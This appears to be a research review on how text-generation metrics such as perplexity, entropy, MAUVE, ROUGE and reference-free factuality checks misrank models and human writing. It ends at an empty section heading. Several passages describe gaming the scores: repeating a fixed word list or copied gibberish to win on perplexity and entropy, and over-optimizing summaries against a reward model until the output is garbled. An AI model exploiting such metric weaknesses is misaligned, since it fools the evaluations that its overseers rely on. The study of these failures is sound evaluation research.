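Periodic-400 produces the same list of words every time, yet it has lower perplexity and higher entropy than Plaid, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Of the twelve trained models in the study, only CoBit-M had lower perplexity than Periodic-400. Mirror-5000, which writes gibberish and then repeats it, beat seven of them.

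The list scores well on perplexity because a 1,024-token text repeats it about two and a half times, and GPT-2 Large can easily predict the repeats. If the repeats had no surprisal, the first pass would have a perplexity of about 2,000, but averaging over the whole text hides this. The entropy is high because 400 different tokens appear about equally often, which gives a value close to log 400, or 5.99.

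This list's entropy of 5.93 is above the 5.2 to 5.7 range that Pynadath and colleagues found in most human texts, so a careful researcher would flag it. Shorter lists avoid this problem. Franca and Tong tried several lengths, and the lists with entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 had perplexities of 4.73 to 7.14, less than half that of real text.

LM1B, a set of news sentences, gave a similar result. A list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for text from the best diffusion model. LM1B's sentences are shuffled, so the real passages jump between stories, which probably raises their perplexity.

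On OpenWebText, though, real text had a lower perplexity than text from any of the twelve trained models, so perplexity doesn't always penalize human writing. Human writing had a higher perplexity than ChatGPT's answers in the detection studies, but on OpenWebText the scorer had trained on similar web pages and the competing models were weak.

### What readers and judges preferred

Franca and Tong also had four LLM judges compare complete texts in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Three of the judges placed all four untrained samplers below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons, mostly because it rated both texts as bad, so its ratings are not very informative.

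The nine human raters saw only real text and text from the trained models. In 300 comparisons of 35-word openings, they rated ELF-M (1628) and Plaid (1594) slightly above real text (1555). Each source appeared in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so these gaps could easily be chance. Nemotron, the most decisive LLM judge, was given the full texts and rated real text far ahead, at 2553 against 2026 for Plaid.

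Perplexity did better in this part of the study than one might expect. Among the twelve trained models, its rank correlation with Nemotron's ratings was 0.90, and the published figures give a correlation of about 0.66 with the human ratings. When nobody is exploiting the score, lower perplexity tends to go with more fluent text, at least for models of this size.

CoBit-M is the main exception. It had the lowest perplexity of the trained models, but human raters put it ninth. Its Self-BLEU of 0.545 shows that its texts share a lot of wording, and it had the worst average rank across Franca and Tong's six comparisons with collections of human text. Taking more refinement steps lowered its perplexity and made its texts more alike. ELF-B's perplexity also fell with more steps, but its repetition was within each text. Both models ended up with lower perplexity than real text, while their collections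 of texts became less like real ones.

### Why unigram entropy is not enough

Unigram entropy is also an average of per-text scores, so it has the same flaw as perplexity. Adding it rules out a text that repeats one word, but it doesn't measure whether the texts differ from each other.

Jiang and colleagues prove that for any model whose texts all have the same length, there is another that produces at most three different texts and has exactly the same perplexity and mean unigram entropy. Their proof treats each text as a point, with its average surprisal on one axis and its entropy on the other. A model's two averages also form a point, which lies among the points for its texts and therefore inside or on the edge of a triangle with three of those texts at its corners. A model that produces those three texts in the right proportions has the same averages.

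Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, prove that a model that produces only two texts can achieve the lowest possible perplexity for any minimum entropy a researcher sets. This is because the best trade-offs lie on the outer edge of the plot, and any point on an edge is a mixture of the two texts at its ends. For example, suppose one text has a perplexity of 6 and an entropy of 5.2, and another has a perplexity of 9 and an entropy of 5.6. A model that alternates between them has a mean entropy of 5.4, which is typical of human writing, and a perplexity of about 7.3. Scoring more samples doesn't help, since it only measures the same two averages more precisely.

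Averages can also hide two opposite faults. Jiang and colleagues mixed 205 texts that repeat a passage with 307 that join unrelated passages. The repetitive texts had too little entropy and the joined ones too much, so their mean entropy was 5.437, almost the same as the 5.443 for real text. Their perplexity was 25% lower. In another test, they made 512 texts from a single article by changing only the names and numbers. No two texts were identical, but they all had the same token at 986 of 1,024 positions.

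Self-BLEU compares texts with each other, and it gives Periodic-400 the worst possible value. But Mirror-5000 scores 0.053, about the same as real text, because its copying happens inside each text. A low Self-BLEU also doesn't show that texts are good, since texts made of random words would share few phrases.

*Position-wise entropy* measures diversity across texts instead of within them. It is the entropy of the first tokens of all the texts, then of the second tokens, and so on, averaged over positions. For Periodic-400 it is 0. Franca and Tong recommend reporting it. They also tried dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy to cancel the reward for collapse. This worked for Periodic-400, but Mirror-5000 beat every trained diffusion model on the adjusted score.

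The reason is that position-wise entropy ignores links between positions. Suppose a writer produces either "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time. Each position has an entropy of 1 bit, for a total of 2, but choosing between two texts takes only 1 bit. In general,

H(G) = (sum of the entropies at each position) − (total correlation)

where the total correlation measures how much the positions depend on each other. Copying half a text raises the total correlation and leaves the entropy at each position as it was. Starting the list of 400 words at a random place each time would also give a high position-wise entropy, though nobody would call the result varied.

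### Comparing models at the same entropy

A milder problem affects ordinary comparisons between models that weren't built to game the metrics. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at slightly different sampling temperatures, and found that the models' ranking depended on the temperatures chosen. In one of the three sets of temperatures, unigram entropy at eight sampling steps ranged from 5.07 to 5.89 across the models. If the models had the same divergence, and unigram entropy tracked the entropy of whole texts, that gap alone would more than double perplexity.

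They propose running each model at many temperatures and plotting entropy against perplexity as a curve, which they call a *generative frontier*. Researchers can then compare models at the same entropy. The decomposition justifies this because, when two models have the same perplexity, the one with higher entropy must have the smaller divergence from the scorer. At the mean entropy of human text, Duo had the lowest perplexity. At a perplexity of 17.5, close to that of real text, CANDI had the highest entropy. The curves cross, which a single comparison would not have shown.

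The method assumes that GPT-2 Large is a good stand-in for human text, and that unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as the entropy of whole texts. Periodic-400 breaks the second assumption, with a unigram entropy of 5.93 and a whole-text entropy of 0. Pynadath and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that unigram entropy approximates the average entropy at each position, which sets an upper limit on the entropy of whole texts. But a model with a higher limit need not have a higher entropy. The assumption is safer for comparing one model at different temperatures than for comparing models of different designs, which is the method's purpose.

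### Comparing whole collections

Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to penalize a model both for producing text that people would not write and for failing to produce the kinds of text that they do write. Instead of averaging grades, MAUVE uses GPT-2 Large to turn each human and machine text into an embedding. It then sorts all the embeddings into clusters, several hundred in the original study, and calculates the share of human texts and of machine texts in each cluster.

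The two sets of shares, P for people and G for the machine, are simple enough to compare directly. The KL divergence between them would be infinite if one side had a cluster that the other lacked, so MAUVE compares each with a mixture of both:

M = λP + (1 − λ)G

For each λ between 0 and 1, the program computes exp(−5 × KL(G‖M)) and exp(−5 × KL(P‖M)) and plots the pair as a point. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. If people divide their texts evenly between two clusters and the machine writes only in the first, the point for λ = 1/2 is (0.24, 0.49). If the machine also divided its texts evenly, the point would be (1, 1).

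Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on GPT-2's continuations of web text. They also scored generative perplexity by its distance from the human value, the target Holtzman and colleagues recommended. By that measure, greedy decoding looked better than plain sampling, with a distance of 11.3 against 19.3. On MAUVE, where higher is better, greedy decoding scored 0.02 and plain sampling 0.88. They also built a decoder that starts with random tokens and then picks each new token to bring the running perplexity close to the human level. Its text came within 0.05 of human perplexity but scored only 0.06 on MAUVE, so matching human perplexity doesn't show that a text is good.

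In a human evaluation of eight combinations of model and decoding method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with ratings of how human the text seemed. The correlation was 0.81 for the distance in perplexity, 0.74 for distinct-4 and 0.60 for Self-BLEU. Eight systems is a small sample for a correlation, and all eight were versions of GPT-2.

To check which kinds of damage MAUVE detects, Jiang and colleagues altered 512 human-written passages of 128 tokens each in several ways.

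| Collection | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 real passages | 26.0 | 4.28 | 0.960 |
| One predictable passage, 512 times | 2.5 | 4.42 | 0.004 |
| 64 passages, 8 times each | 25.7 | 4.27 | 0.057 |
| The most predictable quarter of a larger set | 13.4 | 4.18 | 0.934 |
| 13 tokens from another text in the middle of each passage | 44.2 | 4.31 | 0.958 |
| Four blocks in the wrong order | 49.6 | 4.28 | 0.954 |
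| Doubled spaces | 14.3 | 3.19 | 0.073 |

Perplexity and MAUVE fail in nearly opposite ways. When each of 64 passages appears eight times, perplexity and entropy hardly change, but MAUVE drops sharply. Inserting foreign words or scrambling the order raises perplexity sharply but hardly changes MAUVE. MAUVE represents each passage by the model's state at its last token, which may contain little trace of an error in the middle. Doubling the spaces, which most readers wouldn't mind, almost halves perplexity and drastically lowers MAUVE.

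The row for predictable passages matters most for blandness. Keeping only the passages that GPT-2 Large predicts best halved perplexity but lowered MAUVE by just 0.026. A high MAUVE is defensible because these are still real passages, but it means a model could shift towards more predictable writing without lowering its MAUVE much.

MAUVE also depends on sample size. Franca and Tong found that every trained model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and that Duo fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. MAUVE values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of texts.

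The choice of encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, matters more than the choice of distance measure. Franca and Tong combined five encoders with four ways of measuring the distance between collections. With one encoder, the four measures ranked the models almost identically (average correlation 0.97), but changing the encoder could move ELF-M from second place to ninth. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues had found that changing the encoder made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.993 between results from GPT-2 and RoBERTa. But they compared model sizes and decoding methods within one or two model families, and the differences in quality were large, so most encoders would probably have given the same order.

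One way around this is to avoid using an encoder. Franca and Tong fit a simple compression program to human text and another to a model's text, then measure how many extra bits each needs to encode the other's texts. The program fitted to ELF-M's output needed 0.181 extra bits per byte for human text, while the one fitted to human text needed only 0.050 for ELF-M's output. This suggests that ELF-M writes plausible text but covers only part of what people write. However, the programs use at most the previous two and a half bytes, so they measure spelling and common letter sequences, not whether a paragraph makes sense.

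Jiang and colleagues propose *Kernel Text Discrepancy*, which still uses GPT-2 Large as its encoder but includes the states of all the tokens in a text. It detected the mixture of repetitive and joined texts that entropy had missed. They warn that it is weak on rare failures. If 1% of a model's texts are broken and the rest are perfect, the score is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all were broken.

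All these comparisons treat a collection of human writing as the ideal. A model that avoided the worst writing in OpenWebText would match the collection less closely, so it could get a worse score.

### Variety of wording and variety of content

Most diversity metrics count words, so they may not measure differences in what the texts say. Tevet and Berant (2020) designed two tests of this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. In one, a language model wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and a good metric was expected to rise with the temperature. In the other, crowdworkers wrote five responses with different content, then picked one and rephrased it five times, so both sets varied in wording but only the first varied in content. When asked what someone missed in the first 20 minutes, for instance, a worker might rephrase "Not much"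 as "It was pretty dull".

The table gives the range of rank correlations across three tasks: ending a story, replying to a comment and completing a three-word prompt.

| Measure of diversity | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Sentence-BERT similarity | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

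Distinct-n tracked changes in temperature better than people did, but tracked changes in content much worse. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording. Their second test is deliberately hard for metrics that count words, because the workers had to vary their wording in both sets. They point out that a text's content can hardly change without its words changing too. A low distinct-n is therefore good evidence that a model keeps saying the same thing, but a high one is weak evidence that its content varies.

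Later work supports the distinction. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that content-based metrics were more reliable than form-based ones, such as Self-BLEU, and that there was little agreement between the two kinds. It also warns against measuring diversity without quality, because a random set of sentences can look diverse in both form and content. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) lists newer metrics for variety of meaning and sentence structure. It also repeats Tevet and Berant's point that people struggle to judge the diversity of more than about ten sentences.

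Amin and colleagues stay within that limit by showing an LLM judge eight texts from one model at a time. The judge grades each text's quality and groups the readable ones by content. A formula turns the groups into a diversity score from 0 to 10. Eight texts with the same content score 0, two groups of four score 3.3, and eight different texts score 10. Unreadable texts lower the score.

They used this method, GroupEval, to test a small change to MDLM's sampling. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9 and used less precise random numbers, which makes rare tokens rarer still. With 16 refinement steps, perplexity fell from 358 to 102. Judged diversity rose from 6.0 to 7.6, and quality from 3.9 to 4.4 out of 10, even though unigram entropy fell from 5.79 to 5.35, which could easily be taken as a sign of lost variety. Diversity rose partly because the share of unreadable texts fell from 13.3%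 to 6.6%, and partly because the readable texts were more varied. The same pattern held at 64, 256 and 1,024 steps, with unigram entropy falling each time as judged diversity rose. These results count against the assumption behind generative frontiers that lower unigram entropy means a less varied model.

Amin and colleagues then compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model that other researchers had trained to write well in few steps. GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B, a much newer scorer, both gave DiDi-Instruct the lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7. Because the two scorers agreed, GPT-2 Large's age is unlikely to explain the result. The judge rated MDLM higher on diversity in all eight comparisons and higher on quality in seven, with a tie in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences, and repeating a long enough passage can lower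 perplexity while keeping unigram entropy high. Each comparison used only 40 texts per model, and the judge is a language model with its own biases.

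## Do these scores mark down better summaries?

Summaries can be used to test whether a score penalizes useful information, because readers can compare two summaries with their source and say which conveys it better. Experiments on unprompted web text can't test this, because there is no particular content that such text ought to contain. Summarization is also the field where overlap with a reference text became the standard score.

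### Predicting which summary people prefer

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested ROUGE and log-probability against human choices. This OpenAI study was an early attempt to align a language model with what people want by training it on their judgments. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and the reference texts were the summaries that the posters had added.

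The researchers first fine-tuned models similar to GPT-3 to predict these reference summaries. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model to predict people's choices, and used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to earn high rewards. People preferred the resulting 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the post authors' own about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. Compared with fine-tuning alone, human feedback most improved coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

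Stiennon and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of summaries written by the same model at the same temperature, so a score couldn't do well just by separating good models from bad ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the summary that a labeller preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The first three columns are for Reddit posts and the last is for news articles.

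| Method | 1.3B, fine-tuned | 6.7B, fine-tuned | 6.7B, human feedback | 6.7B, fine-tuned on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 66.9 |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| Log-probability, 1.3B scorer | 58.7 | 54.5 | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| Log-probability, 6.7B scorer | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 62.4 |

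ROUGE only weakly predicted which of the fine-tuned models' summaries labellers would prefer, and it did no better than chance on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. Part of this drop is due to harder comparisons, since labellers also agreed with each other less often on that model's summaries. But the reward model still did clearly better than chance on the same pairs, so the summaries did differ in ways a metric could detect.

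Log-probability fell even further. A weak scorer is probably not the cause. The larger scorer was the same size as the writer, and it did no better than the smaller one on three of the four sets, allowing for sampling error. The scorers had also trained on the reference summaries, so their probabilities partly measured how closely a summary resembled those Reddit users write for their own posts.

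Length explains some of this failure. On Reddit posts, log-probability was higher for the longer summary in at most about 30% of pairs, which suggests that the researchers summed it over each summary instead of averaging it per token. The sum falls with every added word, while labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. Perplexity divides by length and might have done better. Log-probability also tended to be higher for the summary that copied more of the source, and dividing by length might not remove that tendency.

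The same problem appears when researchers use ROUGE to compare whole models. People clearly preferred summaries from the models trained on human feedback, but these models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the fine-tuned ones when each model always chose its most probable next token. At higher temperatures the order reversed, so the choice of temperature could determine which model scored highest.

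One of the paper's examples shows how useful words can lower the score. A man asks for advice about a first date at the beach. The human-feedback model's summary says that the date is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle there, which the reference leaves out. Studies often report an F1 version of ROUGE, which combines recall with precision, the share of the output's words that match. Counting single words, this summary and the fine-tuned model's each match 11 of the reference's 21 words. The human-feedback summary has 28 words and the fine-tuned model's has 25, so their F1 scores are 0.45 and 0.48. "Tomorrow" and "cycling" count against the human-feedback summary, while the other gets credit for "with" in "with a girl" because the reference says "bring with me".

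### Using ROUGE as a target

A score that ranks close pairs poorly can still be useful for improving a system. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues had the 1.3-billion-parameter fine-tuned model write N summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to compare it with the reference. They did this with ROUGE and with three reward models, for N up to 2,048. A larger N means stronger optimization. The selected summaries diverge from the model's ordinary output by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048.

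Selecting summaries by ROUGE improved them a little at first, then made them worse. Quality peaked earlier and at a substantially lower level than with the reward models. The test favored ROUGE, because computing it requires the reference summary, which a system summarizing a new post wouldn't have.

A summary gets the highest possible ROUGE F1 by copying the reference, and a copy can only tie with the reference in a comparison. Maximizing ROUGE therefore can't produce a model whose summaries people prefer to the references, whereas optimizing for the reward models did.

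Reward models also fail when a model is optimized too strongly against them. When the researchers did this with an earlier reward model, the resulting summary of a request for help with learning gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". By that point, people's preferences were the opposite of what the reward model predicted. So ROUGE's main fault as a target is that it stops being useful so early.

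The quality of the references matters for the same reason. On CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, labellers rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Adjusting for length reduced the second figure to 5.68, still slightly above the references. The researchers looked at 20 of the 143 cases in which labellers had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer could assume that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article.

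### GPT-3 and the reference style

By 2022, a model could write summaries from a simple instruction without training on reference summaries. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three models on 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC. BRIO was a leading summarizer fine-tuned on reference summaries. T0 followed instructions but had also been trained on standard summarization datasets. The third was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, apparently without those datasets.

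Three people read the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. They received no definition of quality and were told to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web. The researchers separately computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each of several standard test sets, including CNN and XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries).

| Measure | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
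|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen best, CNN | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Chosen best, BBC | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| ROUGE-L, older CNN articles | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| ROUGE-L, XSum | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| Word pairs not in the article, CNN | 36.2% | 45.2% | 40.7% |
| Word pairs not in the article, BBC | 61.2% | 66.7% | 42.3% |
| Names, dates and figures per 100 words, CNN | 12.9 | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| Names, dates and figures per 100 words, BBC | 9.1 | 9.8 | 8.5 |

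Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but these scored lower than BRIO's on ROUGE-L, by 6.7 points on CNN articles and 20.4 points on XSum. On Daily Mail articles, they scored 11.1 points lower. Earlier work had treated a gap of about 5 points as large enough to trust. BERTScore, which gives credit for synonyms, also ranked BRIO above GPT-3 on all three sets.

The reader ratings and metric scores are based on different articles, which weakens the comparison, especially for the BBC. XSum removes the first sentence of each article and uses it as the reference. BRIO was trained on articles in that form, and about 30% of its summaries of complete BBC articles were obvious failures. Goyal and colleagues replaced those before showing them to readers, but BRIO was still summarizing articles unlike those it was trained on. The CNN comparison is fairer, and it has the smallest gap in ROUGE.

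Readers also disagreed a lot. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one reader chose the runner-up for more than 60%. GPT-3's summaries were about nine words longer on average, but differences in length were only weakly correlated with differences in votes (0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC).

The results for T0 are the best evidence that ROUGE was rewarding familiarity with the references. T0 had higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on the three datasets it had trained on. On Newsroom, the only dataset T0 hadn't trained on, GPT-3 scored slightly higher, with a ROUGE-L of 22.2 against 21.4.

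### Did the scores punish information?

In the CNN results, readers preferred summaries with fewer names, dates and figures per 100 words, which doesn't fit the idea that ROUGE rewards bland summaries and penalizes informative ones. In one example, BRIO's summary gives the average rate on a 30-year mortgage as 5.09% in the week ending June 2. GPT-3's summary is less specific but covers more of the article. It describes rates as slightly down but still well above last year's, and includes the US central bank's interest rate increases to control inflation.

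The difference in density also shrinks or reverses when one counts the details in whole summaries. Multiplying the published densities by the average lengths gives about 7.1 names, dates and figures in a GPT-3 summary of a CNN article and 7.5 in one by BRIO. For BBC articles, the counts are about 2.4 and 1.8. GPT-3's summaries therefore contain roughly as many details, but in more words. Goyal and colleagues similarly had the impression that they contained about as much information but were easier to read.

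ROUGE therefore seems to have penalized departures from the reference style, whether or not they removed detail. Counting names and figures is also only a rough measure of information, because it misses causes and consequences, such as why interest rates rose, and includes irrelevant details.

In *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2023) changed the references while keeping the summaries the same, using the same version of GPT-3. They had three news experts write new references for 200 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 200 from XSum. Each reference had to include the main people or organizations, the date, the event and its result, if the article gave them. The new references were almost exactly as long as the old ones but much more complete. The original XSum references contained 18% of the results that annotators considered important, and the new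 ones contained 98%.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail, original references | CNN/DailyMail, expert references | XSum, original references | XSum, expert references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 34.3 | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| BART-large | 37.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 17.9 |
| PEGASUS | 36.9 | 33.8 | 29.3 | 17.0 |

The figures are ROUGE-L scores. With the expert references, the fine-tuned summarizers BART and PEGASUS lost their lead on CNN/DailyMail and fell far behind on XSum. This ranking was much closer to human ratings, which placed GPT-3 above nearly all the other models on every quality tested. So ROUGE can credit information when the reference contains it.

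Still, the new references differed from the originals in style as well as content. The new CNN/DailyMail references averaged about 19 words per sentence, up from 14, which brought them closer to GPT-3's long sentences. They also reused more wording from the articles. Some of GPT-3's improvement may come from these changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its earlier penalty was for information that the original references lacked.

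A direct test would vary the information and hold the style constant. Suppose an article says that a committee will meet on Tuesday at the disused brewery. One summary is "The committee will meet on Tuesday", and another adds "at the disused brewery". If the reference matches the short summary exactly, the ROUGE-1 F1 scores are 1 for the short summary and 0.75 for the long one. If the reference also names the brewery, the scores are reversed. Whether ROUGE marks down the more informative summary depends here on what the reference writer chose to include.

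The experiment would need many such pairs, where the added detail is a relevant fact, a true but irrelevant one, or a false one. Each article would need several reference summaries, some with the added fact and some without. Readers who hadn't seen the article could then answer questions using only the summary, which would measure what they learned rather than which style they liked. If adding a relevant fact improves readers' answers but lowers the score, the score penalizes information. Comparing each fact with a vague phrase of the same length would separate this effect from a penalty for length.

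Stiennon and colleagues came close to collecting the data needed to answer this question when they asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. But they didn't report the edits' ROUGE or log-probability scores.

### Scores that reward copying

Goyal and colleagues tested seven metrics that compare a summary with the article and don't use the reference when scoring. Two measured overall quality, and the other five checked whether the article supported the summary's claims. None of the seven reproduced the readers' rankings on both CNN and XSum. Several scored GPT-3 low for accuracy, although the researchers rarely found a factual error in its summaries.

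Most of the metrics did give the higher score to whichever model copied more. On CNN articles, where GPT-3 used more of its own wording than BRIO, six of the seven metrics scored it below BRIO. On XSum, where GPT-3 copied more than BRIO, six of the seven scored it above. The exception on XSum was QuestEval, the metric that Deutsch and colleagues had found to score model summaries above human ones. Some of the metrics also depended indirectly on references, because their developers had trained them on reference summaries as examples of accurate text.

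Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured this reliance on copying. They used human ratings of how faithful 16 systems' summaries were to CNN/DailyMail articles. Their measure of copying, *density*, is based on the length of the passages a summary takes word for word from the article. They compared density with FactCC and DAE, two neural networks trained to detect unsupported claims.

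Across individual summaries, FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Copying is a reasonable clue to accuracy when some systems copy and others make things up, since a copied sentence is rarely false. But density doesn't separate accurate paraphrases from inaccurate ones. The table shows how often each method ranked two systems in the same order as people did. The last column covers only systems that were accurate and relatively free in their wording, as the best systems of the time were.

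| Method | All pairs of systems | Accurate systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

In both columns, the two neural networks did no better than the simple measure of copying. Among the best systems, all three did worse than guessing. A researcher who checked them only on the full set of systems would have thought them reliable.

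Durmus and colleagues trained the metric in the last row with a second predictor, which estimated density from the metric's internal representation of the summary. They adjusted the representation to make that predictor fail, removing information about copying. This raised the metric's accuracy on the pairs in the last column from 27.7% to 59.2%, which is still not far above chance.

They found a similar problem in dialogue, where the simple clues were a reply's length and its perplexity under GPT-2. They computed perplexity without the rest of the conversation, so it couldn't measure whether the reply made sense as an answer. Even so, on one of three datasets, a combination of length and perplexity matched human ratings significantly better than any of the trained metrics. This is weak support for perplexity, and mainly shows that the trained metrics had learned little more than these clues.

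Comparing summaries with their articles can also penalize human writers. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used 6,370 BBC articles from the XL-Sum dataset, whose reference summaries were written by the articles' own authors. They compared these references with the output of seven summarizers, from a simple program that copies two sentences to GPT-3.5. Measured against the article, the human references had the lowest score on every test:

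| Score against the article | Human references | Seven summarizers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.107 | 0.242 to 0.365 |
| BERTScore | 0.846 | 0.885 to 0.914 |
| Claims that GPT-3.5 judged to be supported | 0.686 | 0.854 to 0.899 |

Length alone could account for most of the gap in ROUGE. The human references averaged 21 words and the machine summaries 39 to 66. Even if every word comes from a 250-word article, a 21-word summary can score at most about 0.15, while a 60-word summary can reach 0.39.

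Length doesn't explain the low rate of supported claims as easily. The dataset's creators had earlier found that 37% of the English references contained information readers couldn't infer from the article. Gilhuly and Shahzad point out that journalists use background knowledge and write these summaries to attract readers, not to cover everything. One reference reads "Sherwood Forest could get a £13m Robin Hood-themed attraction under new plans." None of the seven machine summaries of that article mentions the £13 million, which also appears in the headline. If the figure isn't in the body of the article, a checker would treat it as invented.

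No readers compared the XL-Sum references with the machine summaries, so the references' low scores don't prove that the metrics marked down better writing. GPT-3.5 judged the claims, and its own summaries scored highest. But when it checked claims from the human references against the references themselves, it accepted 94% of them, so it didn't simply misunderstand the claims. A detail that counts as an error in a strict summary may be useful background for a reader.

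### Newer models and several references

More recent studies mostly find that overlap metrics are largely uninformative about today's summaries, though the metrics are still very common. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of recent summarization papers at three conferences used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. It also tested how much the scores depend on the choice of reference, using collections with several human summaries of each document.

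They first scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same text. On CNN/DailyMail articles, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5. BRIO, a fine-tuned model, had averaged 31.4 on CNN articles and 39.2 on Daily Mail articles. The articles and the method of averaging differ, but the figures suggest that a fine-tuned model can match a reference more closely than another person would. A low ROUGE score is therefore normal for a good summary by someone with different priorities.

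The researchers then drew references at random 100 times and ranked the systems each time. With one reference per article, rankings by ROUGE and BLEU often changed considerably, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. BERTScore gave more stable rankings on the news articles, where one version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable. But BERTScore was also unstable on a collection of texts in 12 genres.

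For that collection, three graduate students rated the human-written references and summaries by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two smaller open models. The metrics had little or no correlation with these ratings, and adding references didn't help. They did somewhat better on news summaries from 2017 to 2019, where more references improved the correlation.

One reason is that the differences in quality were smaller. All four models and the human writers had average relevance scores between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5, so even a good metric would have had trouble ranking them. Still, Claude 3.5 was chosen as the best 17% of the time, compared with 9% for the human references, and a score that treats those references as ideal can't reflect such an improvement. All four models date from 2024, and better models are likely to make the problem worse.

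Checking ROUGE against an LLM judge instead of readers wouldn't show whether ROUGE marks down better summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that LLM judges favour machine summaries over human ones more strongly when the two share fewer words. A judge could therefore disagree with ROUGE because it favours machine writing, rather than because the summary it prefers has better content.

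Overlap metrics still agree with readers in some settings. In the Reddit experiments, ROUGE correctly showed that the models trained on human feedback adapted to news articles better than the fine-tuned Reddit models. Human feedback had produced a large improvement in this comparison, and none of the Reddit models had the advantage of training on news references. ROUGE gave still higher scores to models fine-tuned on those references.

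In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven collections of summaries with human ratings. They report rank correlations, where 1 means the metric gives the same order as the human ratings and −1 means it gives the reverse. ROUGE-L reached 0.55 on news, but BLEU's correlation with human ratings of accuracy was −0.61 on scientific papers. BERTScore ranged from 0.53 on news to −0.46 on government reports. Most of the systems in these collections are older than current chat models, so the positive results may again depend on large differences in quality.

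The negative result for BLEU is probably weak evidence about informativeness. The study was designed to work without reference texts, which suggests that it measured overlap with the source. If so, the score would mostly reflect length, because BLEU penalizes short outputs heavily and the papers were about 28 times as long as their summaries. The effect of copying was easier to see on patents, where three models that copied long passages had high ROUGE scores but people rated their summaries low for clarity.

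Results also vary for written descriptions of computer code. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of the field, includes one study in which higher BLEU scores went with higher human ratings. In another, people chose a language model's descriptions of code changes as the best in 78% of cases, sometimes over those written by programmers, and their preferences had little relation to BLEU or ROUGE scores. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a wider review, found similar inconsistency and notes that researchers validate metrics on different tasks, with human ratings of varying quality. A correlation with human ratings in one study is therefore a poor reason to trust the metric on another kind of text.

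## Do these scores mislead studies of steered and preference-trained models?

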